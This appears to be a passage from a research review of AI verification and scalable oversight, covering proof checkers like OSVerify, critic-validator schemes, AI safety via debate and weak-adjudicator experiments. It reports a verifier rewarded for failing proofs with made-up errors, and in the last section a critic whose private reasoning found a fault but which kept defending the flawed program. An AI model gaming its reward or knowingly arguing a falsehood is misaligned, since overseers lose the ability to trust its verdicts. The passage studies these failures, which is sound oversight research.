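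More careful studies confirm the problem that DeepSeek set out to fix. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied judges that compare two answers and choose the better one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialized judge. A judge can easily guess which of two answers is better, but a model can rarely guess the answer to a math problem, so right answers in mathematical problem-solving almost never came with invalid reasoning.

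A proof reviewer also has few verdicts to choose from. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of flawed university-level proofs in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The figure fell to 55% when its reasons also had to agree with an expert's.

Three studies have compared judges trained only on their verdicts with judges trained on their reasons too:

- Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, rewarded a judge only if its verdict was right and a second model found that its reasons matched a set of reference reasons.
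- Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, had a judge compare two answers on several criteria before choosing between them. A separate model compared the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the judge's choice, and the judge earned a reward for each match.
- Kong and colleagues trained a proof verifier with a meta-verifier that compared its analyses with an expert's.

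The table gives percentages. The tests by Lai and Chen use HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers.

| Study | Measure | Before | Rewarding verdicts | Rewarding reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Right verdicts | 74.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| | Unsound reasons among right verdicts | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Right verdicts | 72.8 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
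| | Right judgments on single criteria | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |
| Kong and colleagues | Flawed proofs rejected | 51.6 | 67.3 | 72.1 |
| | Sound proofs accepted | 76.1 | 65.5 | 66.1 |

Rewarding a model only for its verdicts made its reasons worse in both studies that measured the quality of the reasons. Rewarding the reasons as well improved them a lot and the verdicts a little. In Chen and colleagues' study, about one point of the gain in verdicts came from the separate checker, and the rest came from showing the judge good criteria during training. Kong and colleagues found a larger gain, but it is based on only 94 proofs. So verdict accuracy doesn't always stay flat, as it did for DeepSeek, but nobody has shown that checking reasons during training improves it by much.

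Some of these gains may also come from extra information. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier was given the expert's analysis, Lai and colleagues used reference reasons that Gemini 3 Pro had written or compiled, and Chen and colleagues trained their checker on evaluations by a much larger model. Checking is harder without such help. When Wang and colleagues asked models whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 73% of 49 critiques and GPT-5 mini about 49%. Comparing each critique's main points with a human's raised these figures to 92% and 86%. The sample is tiny, and a critique could fail for being trivial as well as false, but the result is evidence against assuming that any capable model can validate complaints from a prompt alone.

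A checker can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues found that a checker trained in advance became less accurate as the judge learned to write different critiques, while one they kept updating stayed accurate. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple program as the checker instead of a model. Its verifier draws a box around each error it finds in an image, and the program measures how well the box overlaps the correct region. This worked as well as having a model check written explanations.

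Zhang and colleagues also identified a drawback of multiplying the rewards for verdicts and reasons. If the verdict is wrong, the product is zero, so the verifier learns nothing about where the fault was. Training the two skills on separate examples raised one model's score on a test of verdicts from 67.1% to 68.0% and another's from 66.1% to 66.8%. DeepSeek's formula also multiplies rewards, but it gives partial credit for a score that is off by 0.5, which makes the problem less severe.

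Better reasons can matter even when verdicts on a test set stay the same. Lai and colleagues give the example of a judge that correctly prefers a comforting reply to a cold one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. A model trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points instead of comfort, and the judge will keep approving its replies.

Lai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used two judges to train separate copies of the same model. The judges were 74.7% and 74.1% accurate, but the first gave unsound reasons for 59% of its right verdicts and the second for 40%. Rewards rose in both training runs, yet the model trained with the first judge got worse on independent tests while the other improved. Because the judges differed in other ways too, the researchers also compared two that differed only in whether training had rewarded their reasons. The model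 trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons averaged 61.7 across eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the other model.

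## Checking proofs by proposing errors and then validating each one

DeepSeek used its meta-verifier only in training, and its model reviewed proofs without one on the hardest tests. OSVerify, a system from Nie and colleagues (October 2026), validates alleged faults every time it reviews a proof. A critic lists the alleged faults, and a validator rules on each one. "OS" stands for "one-sided", because the system is designed to catch as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping false rejections under a set limit.

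### From a list of complaints to a verdict

The critic first reads the whole proof. A model then splits the proof into two consecutive parts at a suitable boundary, and splits each part again unless it is too small to divide. Two rounds of splitting give up to seven readings: one of the whole proof, two of the halves and four of the quarters. The critic sees the full problem and proof in every reading, but concentrates on one part when reading a half or quarter. A critic that saw only a fragment might report an argument as missing when it appears elsewhere. For the same reason, the critic may report that the author left part of the task undone only when it is reviewing the proof as a whole.

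For each alleged fault, the critic must quote the passage, explain why it fails and show how the failure affects the conclusion. The validator treats the allegation as a hypothesis and counts any fault it cannot confirm as not real. If the critic offers a counterexample, the validator must check that it satisfies every condition of the claim it is meant to refute. In the ant proof, the validator would have to check that no point in the three-rectangle drawing is a corner of all three rectangles. It decides whether a fault is minor or substantial only after confirming that the fault is real.

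The validator normally rules 16 times on each alleged fault $e$. The share of rulings that call the fault substantial estimates $p(e)$, the probability that the validator would confirm it. The proof's score is the highest of these values,

$$s = \max_{e \in G} p(e),$$

where $G$ is the set of alleged faults. A proof with no alleged faults scores 0, and a proof fails if its score reaches a threshold $t$.

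Suppose the false strip claim is judged substantial in 14 of 16 rulings, the misnamed rectangle in one, and the ant leaving the large rectangle in two. The score is the highest of these fractions, 14/16 or 0.875, so the proof fails at a threshold of 0.75. Averaging the three would give 0.35, and the proof would pass despite a fatal error.

### Eight critics, with and without validation

Suppose eight critics read each proof independently. Each one wrongly objects to 10% of sound proofs and finds a real fault in 30% of faulty ones. If any objection is enough to fail a proof, the eight together reject

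$$1 - 0.9^8 = 57\%$$

of the sound proofs and $1 - 0.7^8 = 94\%$ of the faulty ones.

Adding a validator that wrongly confirms one in ten invented faults and correctly confirms nine in ten real ones lowers the chance that a given critic gets a sound proof rejected from 10% to 1%. The chance that it gets a faulty proof rejected falls from 30% to 27%.

| Rule | Sound proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected |
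|---|---|---|
| One critic, no validation | 10% | 30% |
| Eight critics, any objection suffices | 57% | 94% |
| Eight critics, any confirmed objection suffices | 8% | 92% |
| Eight critics, majority vote | less than 0.1% | 6% |

Validation removes nine-tenths of the bad objections but only a tenth of the good ones. Because there are eight chances to find a real fault, losing a tenth of the good objections makes little difference.

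Correlated errors weaken these results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten AI judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the figure for a panel of nine at 2.0 to 2.4. Those panels weren't checking proofs for faults, so the numbers are only a rough guide. But if eight critics were equivalent to three independent ones, they would reject 27% of sound proofs and 66% of faulty ones without validation. With validation, they would reject 3% of sound proofs and 61% of faulty ones. Validation would still be worthwhile, but the review would miss far more faults than the table indicates.

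More sound proofs are rejected if the validator shares the critics' mistakes. A validator that misreads proofs in the same way might confirm 60% of invented faults, and with eight independent critics, 39% of sound proofs would then be rejected despite the validation. Errors that none of the critics can see also limit detection. If one faulty proof in five contains such an error, no validator can raise detection above 80%.

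### When any objection is enough

Researchers call the rule without validation *pessimistic voting*. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting barely improved proof checking, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as they added checks. In their best version, the model checks the whole proof, then the halves, then the quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, this raised the share of wrong solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but it also raised the share of correct solutions that the model rejected from 8% to 15%.

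The researchers then read some of these false rejections. Of 20 by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips and two were nonsense. Of ten by Gemini 3 Pro, eight identified critical errors. But 18 of 20 by the small model Qwen3-30B were nonsense. A validator paired with a weak critic therefore has to reject made-up errors, while one paired with a strong critic mainly has to separate minor slips from fatal errors. Mistakes in the human grades also make a strong critic look worse than it is, because some of the real errors it finds are counted as false rejections.

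### Is an alleged fault easier to judge than a whole proof?

OSVerify relies on the idea that checking a specific claimed error is easier than judging an entire proof. Nie and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that language models often can't locate a reasoning error but can correct it once told where it is.

They also ran their own comparison on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems. The model gpt-oss-120b judged each whole solution 15 times and each alleged fault 15 times. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the votes separated right solutions from wrong ones and real faults from false ones. For whole solutions, AUROC is the probability that a random wrong solution gets more votes for rejection than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on alleged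 faults.

The gap is large, but the two scores come from different material. Some invented faults may be so obviously wrong that any reader would dismiss them, which would make the second task easy for reasons unrelated to focus. People also labelled the solutions, whereas GPT-6 Astra labelled the alleged faults, so the 0.90 measures agreement with a stronger model. It is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b can judge the faults it alleges much as a stronger model would, but weaker evidence of how often either model is right.

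Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a related idea on people. Thirty-two graduates worked on multiple-choice exam questions at three stages. They saw only the question at the first stage, two earlier answers as well at the second, and two critiques of those answers as well at the third. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, but much of the rise came from pooling several people's work. Judging critiques was four percentage points more accurate on mathematics than a vote among critiques that took about the same total effort, and between zero and three points more accurate on the four other exams.

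AI models of early 2025 mostly didn't benefit from seeing competing critiques. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one right critique and one wrong one, it reached the right answer only 56% of the time. But these critiques were complete assessments with rival answers, whereas OSVerify's validator gets a quoted passage and a reason why the passage fails, so it has a specific claim to check.

### Tests against a single judge and a vote

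Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of proofs. Putnam100 contains 50 official solutions to Putnam contest problems and 58 wrong solutions by AI models. Hard2Verify, the source of the ant proof, contains 37 correct solutions and 163 wrong ones, and FirstProof-Eval contains 35 correct and 59 wrong. They chose weak reviewing models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to imitate a reviewer facing problems it can't reliably solve. The models had no reference solutions and no formal proof checker.

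The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected (the paper's TNR) with false rejections capped at 5%. The remaining wrong proofs are false acceptances.

| Model and test | Single judge | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam100 | 0 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 54.4 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, FirstProof-Eval | 0 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
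| gpt-5-mini, Putnam100 | 0 | 58.1 | 82.9 | – |
| gpt-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 66.3 | 82.9 | 85.7 | – |
| gpt-5-mini, FirstProof-Eval | 0 | 42.6 | 60.0 | – |

With gpt-oss-120b, false acceptance therefore fell from 61.6% under voting to 29.6% on Putnam100, and from 64.1% to 42.0% on FirstProof-Eval. The zeros for the single judge make it look worse than it is, because a single verdict has no threshold to adjust. When the judge rejected more than 5% of correct proofs, the researchers scored it as if it had accepted every proof. Voting is a more informative comparison because the researchers could adjust how many of the 16 judges had to object.

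Pessimistic voting exceeded the 5% limit with both models on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, as expected from the arithmetic for eight critics. It did well only with gpt-5-mini on Hard2Verify, where it caught 82.9% of wrong proofs, the same as ordinary voting.

### Does the gain come from extra computing?

OSVerify makes many model calls. On Hard2Verify, the critic proposed about three errors per solution, and the method used roughly 187,000 tokens per solution, about half of them on validation. The researchers therefore also compared the methods at equal token budgets. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting caught 41.4% of wrong proofs, OSVerify caught 86.2%, and OSVerify with a trained validator caught 94.8%.

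More votes would not have closed the gap. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 changed the result from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. Additional votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge rejects a proof.

The 86.2% figure is probably inflated, though. The researchers reported each method's best result within the budget, selected on the test proofs themselves. They could tune both the number of splits and the number of rulings for OSVerify, but only the number of votes for voting. With its standard settings, OSVerify caught 70.4%. Still, extra computing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since voting stopped improving long before it ran out of budget.

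Another experiment comes closer to isolating the validator's effect. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one. Its filter can dismiss a complaint only if the original proof already supplies what was reported as missing or misstated. Nie and colleagues added their validator, which can also dismiss a complaint because its mathematics is wrong. On Hard2Verify, detection rose from 89.6% to 94.4% with a 5% limit on false rejections, and from 0% to 92.6% when they allowed none.

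With 37 right proofs, a 5% limit allows one false rejection, and the stricter limit allows none. The original method caught nearly nine in ten wrong proofs under the 5% limit. It scored zero under the stricter one because of a single right proof that it could not accept without also accepting every wrong one. The gain of about five points is therefore a better measure of what the validator adds to this critic than the much larger second result. Adding splitting and validation to multi-agent debate, in which several agents revise their answers together, brought a similar gain, from 78.8% to 84.6%.

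### Where OSVerify gained little or nothing

On Hard2Verify, gpt-5-mini caught 82.9% of wrong proofs by voting and 85.7% with OSVerify. The trained validator did slightly worse there than the untrained one. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already confirmed a fault in nearly every wrong proof where the critic had reported a real one. Catching the remaining wrong proofs required a better critic, because the validator only checks faults the critic has reported. Splitting the proof into smaller parts helps the critic, but most of the gain comes by the second round.

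With gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, neither voting nor the untrained version of OSVerify caught any wrong proofs when the researchers allowed no false rejections. OSVerify caught none because two of the 50 official solutions, which are correct, each had at least one alleged fault that every ruling called substantial. Sixteen rulings by one model can all make the same mistake, and the rule then treats that mistake as certain.

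More rulings per fault help when the validator's only problem is inconsistency. On FirstProof-Eval, with no false rejections allowed, increasing the rulings per fault from 10 to 30 raised detection from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b and from 13.6% to 52.3% with gpt-5-mini. If the validator upholds an invented fault 80% of the time, it has an 11% chance of upholding it ten times in a row, but almost no chance of upholding it thirty times in a row.

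Results also varied widely when the researchers redrew the rulings from a larger pool. The 70.4% on Putnam100 has a standard deviation of 14.3 points. With gpt-5-mini on FirstProof-Eval and no false rejections allowed, OSVerify averaged 33.9% with a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so its lead over voting's 19.1% means little. These standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from having so few proofs. A 5% limit on false rejections allows two on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets, so a single unusual proof can change a result a lot.

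### Choosing the threshold in advance

For the main results, the researchers chose each threshold using the same correct proofs they used to measure false rejections. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing which proofs are correct.

They therefore ran a separate test with thresholds set on 100 other correct Putnam proofs. With a target of at most 5% false rejections, OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 wrong proofs in Putnam100 and rejected 2 of the 50 correct ones. No voting threshold met that target, so voting accepted every proof. With a target of 10%, OSVerify caught 47 wrong proofs and rejected 3 correct ones, while voting caught 17 and rejected 1. OSVerify therefore outperforms voting even when thresholds aren't chosen on the test set, at least for gpt-oss-120b on Putnam problems. Setting a threshold would be harder for research-level proofs, because it requires a set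 of similar proofs that experts have already confirmed.

### Training the validator

Nie and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b to validate, using 1,687 alleged faults. They counted every fault alleged against a correct proof as not substantial. A fault alleged against a wrong proof may be real or invented, so they kept it as a substantial fault only if an untrained validator that could see the reference answer confirmed it in at least three of five rulings. Without this check, detection on Putnam100 fell from 89.6% to 84.8%.

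The model received a reward whenever its ruling matched the label. Because the validator rules on one named error, it can't get the reward by rejecting the proof for some other reason. This narrows the loophole that DeepSeek's researchers had to close, in which a verifier received the full reward for failing a bad proof even if it had made up the errors it cited.

Training helped most on Putnam100, where detection rose by 19 points under the 5% limit. It rose by only four points on FirstProof-Eval, which the validator had not seen in training. More than 60% of the training examples came from other Putnam problems, so familiarity probably explains part of the difference. Style might also explain some of it, because people wrote the right solutions in Putnam100 and AI models wrote the wrong ones. A reviewer could therefore score well by recognizing official solutions, and a validator trained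 on similar material could learn to do the same. Hard2Verify doesn't have this problem because AI models wrote all its solutions. The untrained OSVerify beat voting there by about 15 points with gpt-oss-120b.

### What it saves the experts

OSVerify is meant to filter proofs before experts read them. Let $w$ be the share of candidate proofs that are wrong, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate. For each right proof that passes, experts read on average

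$$N = 1 + \frac{w\,a}{(1-w)(1-r)}$$

candidates. The 1 is the right proof itself, and the fraction is the number of wrong proofs that pass along with it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct. Without a filter, experts read 20 candidates for each correct one. A filter with a 5% false rejection rate passes about 47.5 correct proofs. If it has voting's false acceptance rate on Putnam100, it also passes 585 wrong proofs, so experts read about 13.3 candidates per correct proof. If it has OSVerify's rate, it passes 281 wrong proofs, and experts read 6.9 candidates per correct proof. The rates from FirstProof-Eval, which are more relevant to research, give 13.8 candidates per correct proof for voting and 9.4 for OSVerify.

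The saving depends on correct proofs being rare. If half the candidates were correct, experts would read about 1.6 candidates per correct proof after voting and 1.3 after OSVerify, a difference that might not justify the computing. The formula also treats every candidate as the same amount of work to read. If the wrong proofs that survive the filter are the most convincing ones, experts will spend longer on each.

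### Research papers and open conjectures

For research mathematics, Nie and colleagues switched to frontier models and ran OSVerify on 11 preprints in which OpenAI's internal model claimed to solve important problems. In every preprint, it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own review had missed and that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions survived correction. OpenAI had released 722 such manuscripts on October 6, 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers depended on.

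Finding confirmed mistakes in all 11 papers is strong evidence that the critic finds real faults. It is weaker evidence about the verdicts, because a pass-or-fail reviewer might reasonably call a mistake minor if it is worth fixing but leaves the main result standing. The researchers also don't report how many invented faults the experts had to read, or what a single judge using the same model would have found.

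Shurui Liu, a co-author of OSVerify, describes two cases that include other reviewers. One concerns an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

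The other case is a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. Its model was older than some of those it outperformed, so the procedure probably contributed to the result. But the system's developers chose to describe these successes, and there is no count of errors that OSVerify missed and other reviewers caught.

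The developers also used OSVerify inside a system that writes proofs, where it rejected failed attempts until one passed. This system proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory linking number theory and geometry. Experts confirmed the proofs, so OSVerify's final verdicts were right in these cases, which the preprint reviews could not show. According to Liu, checking a paper typically takes one to five hours.

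Mathematicians can avoid needing such a reviewer by writing a proof in Lean, where a program checks every step. But Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, points out that the program can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and four weeks later one was still in dispute for this reason. Experts had to check only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs, but the statements included 218 definitions written specially for the purpose. A critic could also look for mismatches between definitions and their intended meanings, although Nie and colleagues did not test OSVerify on this task.

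OSVerify's reported tests are all in mathematics, where a validator can often check a reported error by reading the proof and working through a counterexample. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 study, tested AI fault-finding without such a validator on a broader range of scientific papers. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were real. Eight runs of the same model rarely found the same errors. Today's models are much stronger, but a reported error in a measurement or an image may still depend on data that the paper leaves out, in which case a validator that reads only the paper can't check it.

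## Adding one critic to a weaker AI adjudicator

OSVerify's validator rules on one alleged fault at a time, but in most experiments with AI judges the adjudicator rules on the whole answer after reading arguments about it. The adjudicator is usually a weaker model than the ones arguing and stands in for a human overseer. The early experiments used debate, and their results conflicted, partly because the adjudicators received different kinds of help.

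### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. Suppose one system, Alice, recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human then has to judge only this last point in dispute, rather than everything about both places.

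A counting problem shows how much this could achieve in theory. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below one million. Instead of the judge testing every number, Alice states how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

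Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge limited to quick calculations can verify one AI system's answer only if it comes with a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class and includes finding the best move in many board games. The original scheme could require an honest debater to do impractical amounts of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions that keep the honest side's work manageable even when the dishonest side computes far more.

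Neither result tests whether real models argue well or whether real judges follow their arguments. In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The researchers had no debaters that could outthink the judge, so they hid the rest of the image from it to give the debaters more information than the judge had.

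### Hidden evidence and assigned answers

Later experiments kept this design. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. (People did better than the AI judges under every procedure.) But an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate gave the judge part of what it would have learned from the text, so we can't tell from this result whether a critic helps an adjudicator that already has all the evidence.

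Another problem with the consultancy score is that it depends on how often the consultant argues for the right answer. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that believed every consultant would score 50%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, those consultants chose correctly 84% of the time, so the same judge would score 84%. Ordinary use of AI is closer to the second arrangement. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy, but nobody has assigned that model a wrong answer.

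Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judge saw the same information as the debaters. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate when judging a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, were less accurate. When the debater that picked its own answer picked a wrong one, judges rejected it far more often in debate than in consultancy. When it picked the correct answer, judges accepted it slightly less often in debate, because the opponent had to object either way.

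### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed both problems in May 2026 by hiding nothing from the adjudicator and assigning nobody a position. They compared four arrangements, using the same answers wherever possible:

- A single judge sees the problem and the answer.
- In consultancy, it also reads two speeches in which the author defends the answer.
- With a critic's report, it reads the critic's initial assessment but no speeches.
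- In a full debate, it reads that report and two rounds of speeches by the author and the critic.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid is correct if every cell matches the answer. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model was both author and critic, and the weaker one was the adjudicator.

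The researchers scored verdicts by *macro-F1*, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight even when one kind is rarer. Let $R$ be the number of right answers that the adjudicator passes, $W$ the number of wrong answers that it fails, and $e$ its total number of errors. Then

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2R}{2R+e} + \frac{2W}{2W+e}\right).$$

In the larger Qwen pair, about 737 of every 1,000 programs were right and 263 were wrong. After consultancy, the adjudicator passed about 160 wrong programs and rejected 35 right ones, so $R = 702$, $W = 103$ and $e = 195$, for a score of about 0.70, or 70 points. After a full debate, it passed 87 wrong programs and rejected 34 right ones, for a score of about 83. An adjudicator that passed every program would get 74% of verdicts right but score only 42.

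The table gives the gains in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Author and critic | Adjudicator | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critic's report over single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) |
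| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) |

Three pairs gained a lot, and two showed no measurable gain. Smaller gains are still possible in those two, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about three to five points there.

The critic did not achieve this just by making the adjudicator stricter. In the larger Qwen pair, false acceptance fell from about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy to 33% after debate, while false rejection stayed just under 5% of correct programs. In both puzzle pairs, false rejections fell along with false acceptances.

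The first gain in the table depends partly on the adjudicator's prompt. The original prompt instructed it to distrust the author's defense and to look for a concrete input that breaks the program. Some adjudicators invented one. In one debate, both the author and the critic correctly described a working program, but the adjudicator failed it for writing to the wrong end of a list, although the preceding line prevents this. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, consultancy improved by about eight points, debate barely changed, and the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They did not repeat this test on the puzzle pairs, so those gains might shrink too. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, with or without a critic, partly because the model more often gave verdicts in an unreadable format.

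### Is the critic a better judge than the adjudicator?

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions that must both hold. The critic must classify answers better than the adjudicator does alone, and the adjudicator must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

We can see the first condition easily if we count the critic's agreement or disagreement as a separate verdict. Each entry below gives the false acceptances, then the false rejections, as percentages of all answers.

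| Pair | Critic's own verdict | Single judge | Adjudicator with critic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.2 + 3.5 | 17.0 + 4.7 | 7.9 + 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 8.3 + 0.8 | 13.3 + 10.8 | 9.2 + 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 20.2 + 1.7 | 16.0 + 21.0 | 19.2 + 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 17.3 + 3.0 | 13.0 + 3.7 | 14.9 + 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 13.0 + 10.7 | 11.3 + 13.8 | 11.1 + 11.4 |

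In the three pairs that gained from adding a critic, the critic made far fewer errors than the adjudicator did alone. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic made more errors than its adjudicator did alone, and the smaller Qwen critic made about as many. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage was not enough to predict a gain.

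With a critic's report, every adjudicator that improved ended up about as accurate as the critic, and none was clearly more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 had been much too strict on its own, so this improvement meant passing slightly more wrong answers. These results look more like adjudicators adopting a better model's verdict than sorting its good objections from its bad ones. An adjudicator that sorted them should sometimes beat both the critic and its own unaided judgment, as the contractors who edited CriticGPT's reports did.

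That would also explain why the critic had to be the better judge. In principle, even a critic that makes more errors overall could help by pointing out a fault that the adjudicator would miss but can confirm, such as the three rectangles in the ant proof. But the adjudicator would have to confirm real faults and dismiss invented ones, and these experiments offer little evidence that any adjudicator did both.

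### Checking the critic or taking its word

To measure the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the adjudicator did any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the puzzle's rule. In every arrangement, the three adjudicators that gained had done some checking of their own for 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts.

The other two models checked less often when a critic was present. The checking rate for gpt-oss-20B was 67% as a single judge and 82% in consultancy, but 16% with a critic's report and 31% in a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rates in the same four settings were 61%, 67%, 25% and 53%. The code prompt told the adjudicator to trace at least one example, so an instruction to check isn't enough to make a model do it.

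These drops are too large to be sampling noise, since each rate has a margin of roughly 10 to 13 points, but they may not explain the missing gains. When gpt-oss-20B's checking rate fell from 67% to 16%, its error rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.0%. Either its checks had been helping little, or the critic's verdict made up for most of the loss.

The same two pairs also failed to meet both conditions. No pair had a better critic but an adjudicator that didn't check, or a careful adjudicator but a critic no better than itself, so the experiment can't show whether both conditions are necessary. The pairs that gained also used more capable models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairs.

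### A fault the critic found and then defended

One problem from the larger Qwen pair asks for a tree, a branching diagram that starts from a single root. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything that branches from it. Given the number of points, $n$, and a target, $s$, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to $s$, or report that none exists. The root's subtree contains all $n$ points and each of the other $n-1$ subtrees contains at least one, so the total is at least $2n-1$. The author's program rejected a target only if it was below $n$ or above the maximum.

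Judging alone, the adjudicator traced the sample inputs and one other easy case, then wrongly passed the program. In the debate, the critic also endorsed the program in its report. But the transcript included the private reasoning behind the critic's next speech, in which it worked out the $2n-1$ limit and realized that the program would accept an impossible target. It then recalled the instruction to "Always represent your position as correct" and kept defending the program.

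The adjudicator tested $n=3$ and $s=3$. No tree with 3 vertices has subtree sizes that add up to 3, because the minimum sum is 5. The program still answered "Yes" and printed a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5. The adjudicator ruled that both the program and the critic were wrong.

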